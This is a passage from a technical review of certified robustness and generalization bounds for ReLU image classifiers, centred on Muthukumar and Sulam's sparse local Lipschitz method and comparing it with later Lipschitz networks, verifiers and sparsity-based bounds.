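In *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023) say it is unclear whether localized products of norms have any advantage over other local methods, which can be more accurate with a similar amount of computation. SparseLip's results on regularized networks are some evidence against this doubt, at least for small fully connected networks. For training, Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues prefer a tighter global bound.

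Their own bound splits each ReLU into a linear part with slope ½ and a remainder whose slope lies between −½ and ½. For two weight matrices W and G with a ReLU between them, this gives

½ × ‖GW‖ + ½ × ‖G‖ × ‖W‖,

which is never larger than the plain product. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that W and G each have norm 3 but together stretch vectors by at most 1.5. The new bound is then 0.75 + 4.5 = 5.25, against 9 for the plain product. Nothing prevents anyone from applying this formula to a reduced network, so the tighter global method and the sparse local one could work together.

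### Deterministic certification in 2025 and 2026

For Euclidean perturbations, the leading methods are now randomized smoothing and networks built or trained to have a small Lipschitz constant, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026). Networks of the second kind are now far larger than the MNIST networks that Muthukumar and Sulam certified, which had about 650,000 weights. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained models with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and reported certified accuracy up to 8 percent higher than earlier Lipschitz models at a radius of 1.

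LipNeXt has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 by design. It keeps its weight matrices exactly orthogonal throughout training and replaces convolutions with shifts of the image's features. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) extends such designs beyond classification with a Lipschitz-constrained version of DeepLabV3, a convolutional network that labels every pixel.

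Sparse local analysis helps little with these networks. They are designed to have a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, and a network that achieves this is as steep near each input as its global bound allows. Many also avoid ReLU. LipNeXt uses a variant of the absolute value, and MaxMin passes on both of its inputs, so neither produces the stable zeros that SparseLip deletes. Huang and colleagues had to clip MaxMin to create constant outputs.

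SparseLip is more relevant to ordinary, already-trained ReLU networks. Its strongest competitors there are verifiers based on bound propagation, such as α,β-CROWN. These enclose each neuron's output between linear functions and pass the bounds through the network. If the result is inconclusive, they split the problem into cases according to whether an unstable neuron is on or off, and repeat. Given enough time, this can settle whether an adversarial example exists, whereas SparseLip can't settle the question when it fails to certify an input.

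The number of cases can grow exponentially. Han and Kim (2025) say in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* that the number of unstable neurons severely limits such verifiers and makes them infeasible for larger networks. They use linear functions to replace the unstable ReLUs that contribute most to the local Lipschitz constant, then retrain the network. The largest network they tested had 17 million parameters. SparseLip avoids splitting into cases by keeping unstable neurons in the reduced matrix and bounding them all together, which is faster but less precise.

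Muthukumar and Sulam showed that SparseLip can beat two earlier Lipschitz estimators on regularized networks. They did not compare it with α,β-CROWN, GloRo Nets or the method of Huang and colleagues, so their results do not show that it was among the best certification methods, even as of 2023.

### Architecture, scale and the choice of distance

Muthukumar and Sulam tested only fully connected networks on images of digits. They say ImageNet would require convolution and pooling, which they leave to future work. Convolution does not look like a serious obstacle, since Huang and colleagues applied the same kind of deletion to convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

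The certificate would be harder to extend to attention, the central mechanism of transformer models. Brau and colleagues point out that standard attention layers, unlike most common network layers, are not Lipschitz. Without a finite global Lipschitz constant, the certificate would have no global bound to use when the sparsity level is zero. It would need a bound that holds only near the input and some replacement for inactive neurons.

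The experiments also measure perturbations only by Euclidean length. The theory extends to other norms, but the certificates it gives for them may be valid without being useful. Leino and colleagues found the product of layer norms loose when the attacker may change every pixel by up to a fixed amount. An attacker who may change a few pixels by any amount poses a different problem, because turning a single black pixel white already moves the image a distance of 1. *Certified Robustness Against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (Pal, Vidal and Sulam, 2024) presents a separate classifier for such attacks, which improved on the best earlier certificates for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images.

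Muthukumar and Sulam have since questioned whether any norm is the right measure of a change to an input. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) starts from a photograph of a rose hip. Noise, blur and a change in colour saturation leave the fruit recognizable, while another change of exactly the same size turns the picture into one of a different class. A classifier that kept its answer for every change of that size would misclassify the picture whose class had changed. A smaller limit on the size of changes would avoid this error but would also exclude the harmless ones.

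Their alternative, projected displacement, measures how far a perturbation moves an image towards examples of other classes. For an input x, they select 50 training images from each other class. For each selected image x′, they divide the component of the perturbation δ in the direction from x to x′ by half the distance between the two images. The threat is the largest of these values, or zero if δ points away from all the selected images. A perturbation that moves x halfway to one of the selected images therefore has a threat of at least 1, whatever its Euclidean length.

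They tested projected displacement on ImageNet with 150 common corruptions (30 types at five levels of severity), each applied to 5,000 images. For unsafe changes, they used the differences between pairs of images from different classes. No limit on the largest pixel change could exclude the unsafe changes without also excluding many of the corruptions. Projected displacement and DreamSim, a measure trained on human judgements of similarity, could both separate most of the corruptions from the unsafe changes. But projected displacement also gave high threat values to severe weather and digital corruptions, which they had counted as safe. They argue that these corruptions remove most of the useful information from the image.

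Muthukumar and colleagues then attacked six leading robust classifiers with perturbations limited to 16/255 per pixel, both with and without also requiring the perturbations to have low threat. The best network's accuracy under attack rose from 25 to 32 percent with the requirement. Some rise is unsurprising, because the requirement leaves the attacker fewer options. The change in ranking is more informative. XCiT-L12 came last under the ordinary limit, with 4 percent, but reached 17 percent with the requirement and overtook a rival that reached 13 percent. These figures come from attacks and are not certificates. A Euclidean certificate could not replace them, because low-threat perturbations include heavy noise and blur that lie far outside any Euclidean ball small enough to exclude changes of class.

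## What the paper proves about robustness on new data

Unlike a certificate, which covers one input at a time, robust generalization concerns a whole population of inputs. If attacks succeed on 5 percent of a network's training images, the rate on new images could be higher. Muthukumar and Sulam prove an upper limit on that increase for attacks of Euclidean length up to ν on inputs of length at most 1.

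### Why sensitivity to the weights matters

If someone picks a network before seeing the data, its error rate on m random examples is an average of m independent results. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average is likely to be from its expected value. With 55,000 images, the error rate on the sample is within 0.6 percentage points of the true rate, with 95 percent probability.

Training undermines this argument because it picks a network that does well on those particular images. The guarantee therefore has to hold for every network that training could have produced. For a finite list of N networks, this weakens the guarantee only a little, since the calculation depends on N only through ln N. A list of a million networks raises the 0.6 points to about 1.3. But weights vary continuously, so training could produce infinitely many networks.

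In the appendix to their preprint, Muthukumar and Sulam deal with this by laying a finite grid over the space of networks, fine enough that every network is within 1/m of a grid point. They then connect the trained network's error on new data to its error on the training data in three steps:

1. On new data, move from the trained network to the nearest grid network.
2. For the grid network, move from new data to the training data, using Hoeffding's inequality for the whole grid at once.
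3. On the training data, move back from the grid network to the trained one.

Steps 1 and 3 add little to the bound if a small change in the weights causes only a small change in the output. The usual way to limit the change in output is with a global constant, the most the output can change per unit of change in the weights. For a network with K hidden layers, Muthukumar and Sulam bound this constant by (K + 1) × (1 + ν) times a product of bounds on the layers' norms. This constant has the same weaknesses as the global bound in certification.

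### Neurons that stay inactive when the weights change

Their alternative is a second version of the SLL property, with respect to parameters and under attack. A network h has it at an input x if there are a set I of s neurons, a radius r and a scale l such that

‖ĥ(x + δ) − h(x + δ)‖ ≤ l × ‖ĥ − h‖, with every neuron in I inactive in both networks at x + δ,

for every network ĥ within distance r of h and every perturbation δ of length up to ν. The radius now limits the change in the weights, while the size of the attack is fixed in advance.

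Muthukumar and Sulam use the angle between a neuron's weights and its input to find neurons that stay inactive when both the input and the weights change. They assume a network without biases, so a neuron is inactive when this angle is at least 90 degrees. If the weights and the input both have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart, the pre-activation is −0.5. An attack of length 0.1 can raise it to at most −0.4. The attacked input has length at most 1.1, so the neuron stays inactive as long as its weights move by no more than 0.4 / 1.1, or about 0.36.

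The critical angle of a layer at sparsity level s is the s-th largest angle between the input and the neurons' weight vectors, so at least s neurons point at least that far away from the input. With 55,000 training images, the grid is so fine that the change in the weights hardly matters, and the angle needed to keep these neurons inactive depends almost entirely on the attack size ν, measured relative to the input. The angle is about 96 degrees for ν = 0.1 and 120 degrees for ν = 0.5. No angle is enough for ν = 1, because an attack of that size can cancel the input.

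In later layers the test is stricter. The method computes each angle as if the layer's input had the greatest length that the full norms of the earlier layers allow. If that length is 5 but the actual input has length 1, even a neuron pointing exactly opposite to the input scores only −0.2, and the guarantee fails once ν reaches 0.2. The full norms therefore still affect which neurons count as stable.

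### One bound for every reduced matrix

Different inputs switch off different neurons, so the scale has to hold for every reduced matrix of a given size. There are more than 10¹⁴⁹ ways to keep 250 rows out of 500, so checking each one is impossible. Muthukumar and Sulam instead use the reduced babel function, written μ, which measures how closely a matrix's rows can align after a given number of rows and columns are removed.

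To compute it, take one of the remaining rows and add up the absolute cosines of its angles with the other remaining rows. For each pair, use the choice of columns that makes the cosine largest. The function's value is the largest such total over all choices of rows. Lemma 4.10 then says that no reduced matrix of that size has an operator norm above

√(1 + μ) × the length of the longest row.

Two rows of length 1 with inner product 0.5 have μ = 0.5, so the bound is √1.5, or about 1.22. Deleting one row leaves no other row to compare it with, so μ = 0 and the bound falls to 1. The reduction can be modest in a larger matrix. If 500 rows of length 1 all have inner products of 0.1 with one another, deleting half of them lowers the bound from 7.1 to 5.1.

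Deleting columns can make the bound worse. For example, the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, and the bound for the full matrix is √2. Deleting the second column makes the rows parallel and raises the bound to 2, although the norm of the remaining matrix is still √2.

### The bound, term by term

Corollary 5.8 combines these pieces for a network with no biases. With probability at least 1 − α, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the rate of misclassification under attack on new data is at most

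training error under attack + √((E + ln(2/α)) / m) + (1 + ν) × P / (γ × m).

The training error here is stricter than misclassification error. An example counts as fully correct only if its margin under the worst attack is at least γ, and as partly wrong if that margin is between 0 and γ. Finding the worst attack exactly is intractable in general, but certificates could give an upper bound on this error.

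The square-root term comes from the grid, and E is the logarithm of the number of grid points. The term can be called the counting term because E grows in proportion to the number of weights.

The last expression, the sensitivity term, accounts for the error from moving to the grid and back. It is the only term that sparsity affects. P is the product of the Lemma 4.10 bounds over all layers. At a sparsity level of zero, P depends on the full matrices, and the result is an ordinary global bound.

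The size of the attack, ν, also enters only the sensitivity term, which shrinks as 1/m. Muthukumar and Sulam contrast this with earlier bounds by Dong Yin and colleagues and by Pranjal Awasthi and colleagues, in which the contribution of ν shrinks as 1/√m. With 55,000 examples, 1/√m is about 235 times as large as 1/m. The faster rate comes from using a very fine grid, which makes the counting term larger, and not from sparsity. Muthukumar and Sulam note that the same argument with the global constant also puts ν in a term of order 1/m.

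The result also requires m unlabeled inputs in addition to the m training examples. The unlabeled inputs give a fair sample of how often neurons stay inactive on new inputs, which the training examples don't because the trained network depends on them. Muthukumar and Sulam choose sparsity levels that work for all 2m inputs, so a single input with few stable inactive neurons can lower the level for the rest.

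Muthukumar and Sulam call the extra unlabeled data a mild requirement because it only doubles the sample, but their proof uses it loosely. The estimate in their appendix allows for a failure rate of about 0.16 on new inputs when m is 55,000, even if every unlabeled input passes. A sharper standard inequality would easily fix this, reducing the rate to about 0.01.

### Why the bound is vacuous for large networks

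An error rate cannot exceed 1, so an upper bound above 1 is vacuous. A network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 500 neurons and 10 outputs has 784 × 500 + 500 × 500 + 500 × 10 = 647,000 weights. Muthukumar and Sulam use a split of MNIST with 55,000 training images. The square root of the ratio of weights to training images is about 3.4.

This figure leaves out constants and logarithms, but a more careful calculation does not make the bound useful. If each weight could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 647,000 networks, and Hoeffding's inequality applied to all of them would still allow a gap of about 2.0. The actual grid is much finer, so the allowed gap is larger. Reducing the square root of the simple ratio to 0.1 would take about 65 million images.

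The sensitivity term is often much smaller than the rest of the bound. If P is 1,000, γ is 1 and ν is 0.1, it equals 0.02, and halving P would lower the total bound by 0.01. Sparse analysis therefore improves the smaller part of the bound, unless the product of norms is comparable to the number of examples.

Muthukumar and Sulam say that the result is vacuous when the weights far outnumber the examples. They attribute this to the proof technique and conjecture that combining SLL with other methods from learning theory could remove the dependence on the network's dimensions.

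### The effect of width

To measure the benefit of sparsity, Muthukumar and Sulam trained networks with one hidden layer of various widths on MNIST and SVHN, without regularization. They divided the sparse local scale by the global constant for a range of attack sizes. A ratio of 1 means sparsity gives no benefit.

For moderate attacks, the ratio was well below 1 and fell further as the networks became wider. For large attacks, it returned to 1 because no useful set of neurons was guaranteed to stay inactive. This agrees with the angle condition, which becomes harder to meet as ν grows.

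These measurements cover only the sensitivity term. Doubling the width of a one-hidden-layer network also doubles its number of weights, which raises the counting term by about 41 percent. The experiment shows that wide networks have more neurons that stay inactive under small perturbations, but the theorem does not yield a useful error bound from this.

### Replacing the count with PAC-Bayes

Muthukumar and Sulam took up their own conjecture in *Sparsity-aware generalization theory for deep neural networks*, presented at the 2023 Conference on Learning Theory. The paper combines stable inactive neurons with PAC-Bayes bounds, which need no grid.

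A PAC-Bayes bound compares two probability distributions over networks. The prior has to be independent of the training data used in the bound. The posterior may depend on that data, and here it consists of the trained network with random noise added to its weights. The bound limits the average error of networks drawn from the posterior. Instead of the number of weights, it contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the posterior is from the prior. When both are Gaussian with the same variance σ², the divergence is

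(distance between the trained weights and the center of the prior)² / (2σ²).

Suppose this distance is 10 and there are 55,000 examples. With σ = 0.1, the standard theorem adds about 0.21 to the average training error. With σ = 0.02, it adds about 1.07, which makes the bound vacuous. The bound therefore also depends on sensitivity to the weights, and is good only if the network's output hardly changes under fairly large noise.

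The standard theorem covers only the noisy networks. To get a bound for the trained network itself, Muthukumar and Sulam use a derandomization method by Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter, which works when noise rarely changes the relevant quantities by much. Nagarajan and Kolter's own bound becomes arbitrarily large if any neuron is close to its threshold. Muthukumar and Sulam avoid this as they do in their certificate, by requiring only s neurons per layer to stay inactive.

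The resulting bound on the error rate adds three quantities:

- the share of training examples whose margin is below a threshold;
- 2K times the share of training inputs for which some layer has too few neurons safely below their thresholds;
- a term that grows as the square root of the KL divergence divided by m.

The theorem covers fully connected ReLU networks without biases. It makes no assumption about how sparse a trained network will be and requires no unlabeled data. A few inputs may fail the sparsity condition, though this loosens the bound. The sparsity levels and norm limits must be either fixed in advance or chosen from a grid of candidates, and using a grid loosens the bound slightly. The thresholds for the margin and for inactivity still involve products over the layers, so few training examples may meet them in a deep network.

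Sparsity now affects the main term through an effective width, which limits how much noise the theorem allows. The simplified theorem multiplies each count of neurons by a logarithm, so the gain is smaller than the name "effective width" suggests. Between two layers of 500 neurons, the effective width falls below 500 only if at least 420 neurons in each layer are guaranteed to stay inactive. On MNIST, the 784 inputs alone contribute about 2,600 to the effective width, however sparse the hidden layers are. The authors compute their numerical results from a sharper version of the theorem.

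Muthukumar and Sulam trained networks with one hidden layer of 100 to 1,000 neurons on MNIST, with a penalty that kept the weights close to the center of the prior. For one prior, they trained a network on 5 percent of the training data and used its weights as the center. With this prior, the bound was below 1 for the network of width 100, which has about 79,000 weights, more than the number of training images. With a prior centered on zero weights, the bound was close to 1, which barely limits the error. Much of the success therefore comes from choosing a good center for the prior.

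The bounds did not grow sharply with width. Muthukumar and Sulam think this is because, in wider networks, a smaller share of the weights connected neurons outside the stable inactive sets. The effect was strongest for small changes in the weights.

The paper shows that a bound on ordinary error can avoid an explicit count of the weights. It does not prove the original conjecture, which concerned error under attack. One lemma allows the input and the weights to change together, but the main theorem sets the change in the input to zero. Extending the theorem to attacks looks feasible, but neurons would need to stay inactive under larger changes, and the bound would probably be weaker.

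### Later bounds based on sparsity

Researchers have since asked how much activation sparsity can achieve without any condition on stability. In *Nearly Tight Rademacher Bounds for Sparsely Activated Neural Networks*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) study networks with one hidden layer of s neurons (s is the width here, not a number of zeros), at most k of which are active at any input. They bound the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random signs attached to the data.

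With limits on the weights and biases, the main part of Li and colleagues' bound grows as √(sk/m), up to logarithms, where s is the network's width. This bound omits the square root of the input dimension that appeared in an earlier bound by Awasthi and colleagues. Li and colleagues also prove that the dependence on s is unavoidable in the worst case, because a network can divide its neurons into s/k groups and use a different group to fit the signs in each region of the input space.

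If half of the neurons can be active, as in the MNIST networks, √(sk) is only 29 percent smaller than s, its value for a network with no sparsity. A large improvement requires much sparser activity or some further property of the trained network, such as stability, which Li and colleagues point out their bound does not use. Their result applies to every network in the class, while the COLT bound depends on the particular trained network.

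The set of inputs matters as well. If a network without biases has at most k active neurons at every point of a ball around zero, it can have at most 2k neurons with nonzero weights. This is because, for almost every input x in the ball, each such neuron is active at x or −x, and at most k are active at each. The dependence on the total width then disappears, but it returns if the biases are large enough.

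In *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, Nong and Ledent (2026) use zeros among the weights rather than among the activations. They compare their result with others for a layer of width d with h nonzero weights, setting every layer's norm to 1 and ignoring depth. The last column gives the values of their formulas for d = 500, h = 25,000, an effective width of 100 and 55,000 examples.

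| Type of bound | Growth | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nonzero weights (Nong and Ledent) | √(h / m) | 0.67 |
| All weights | √(d² / m) | 2.1 |
| Activation sparsity (Muthukumar and Sulam, COLT) | √(h × effective width / m) | 6.7 |
| Earlier norm-based bounds | √(h × d / m) | 15 |

In this example, the bound based on activation sparsity is tighter than the earlier norm-based bounds but looser than one based on the number of weights. The comparison does not include bounds with a data-dependent prior, which depend on the weights' distance from a partly trained network rather than on their size.

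Nong and Ledent also trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with a penalty that favors near-zero weights. Their bounds were much tighter than a count of all the weights would give. They acknowledge that the bounds are still vacuous for large, deep networks, and say the same is true of every bound of this kind that does not use a data-dependent prior.
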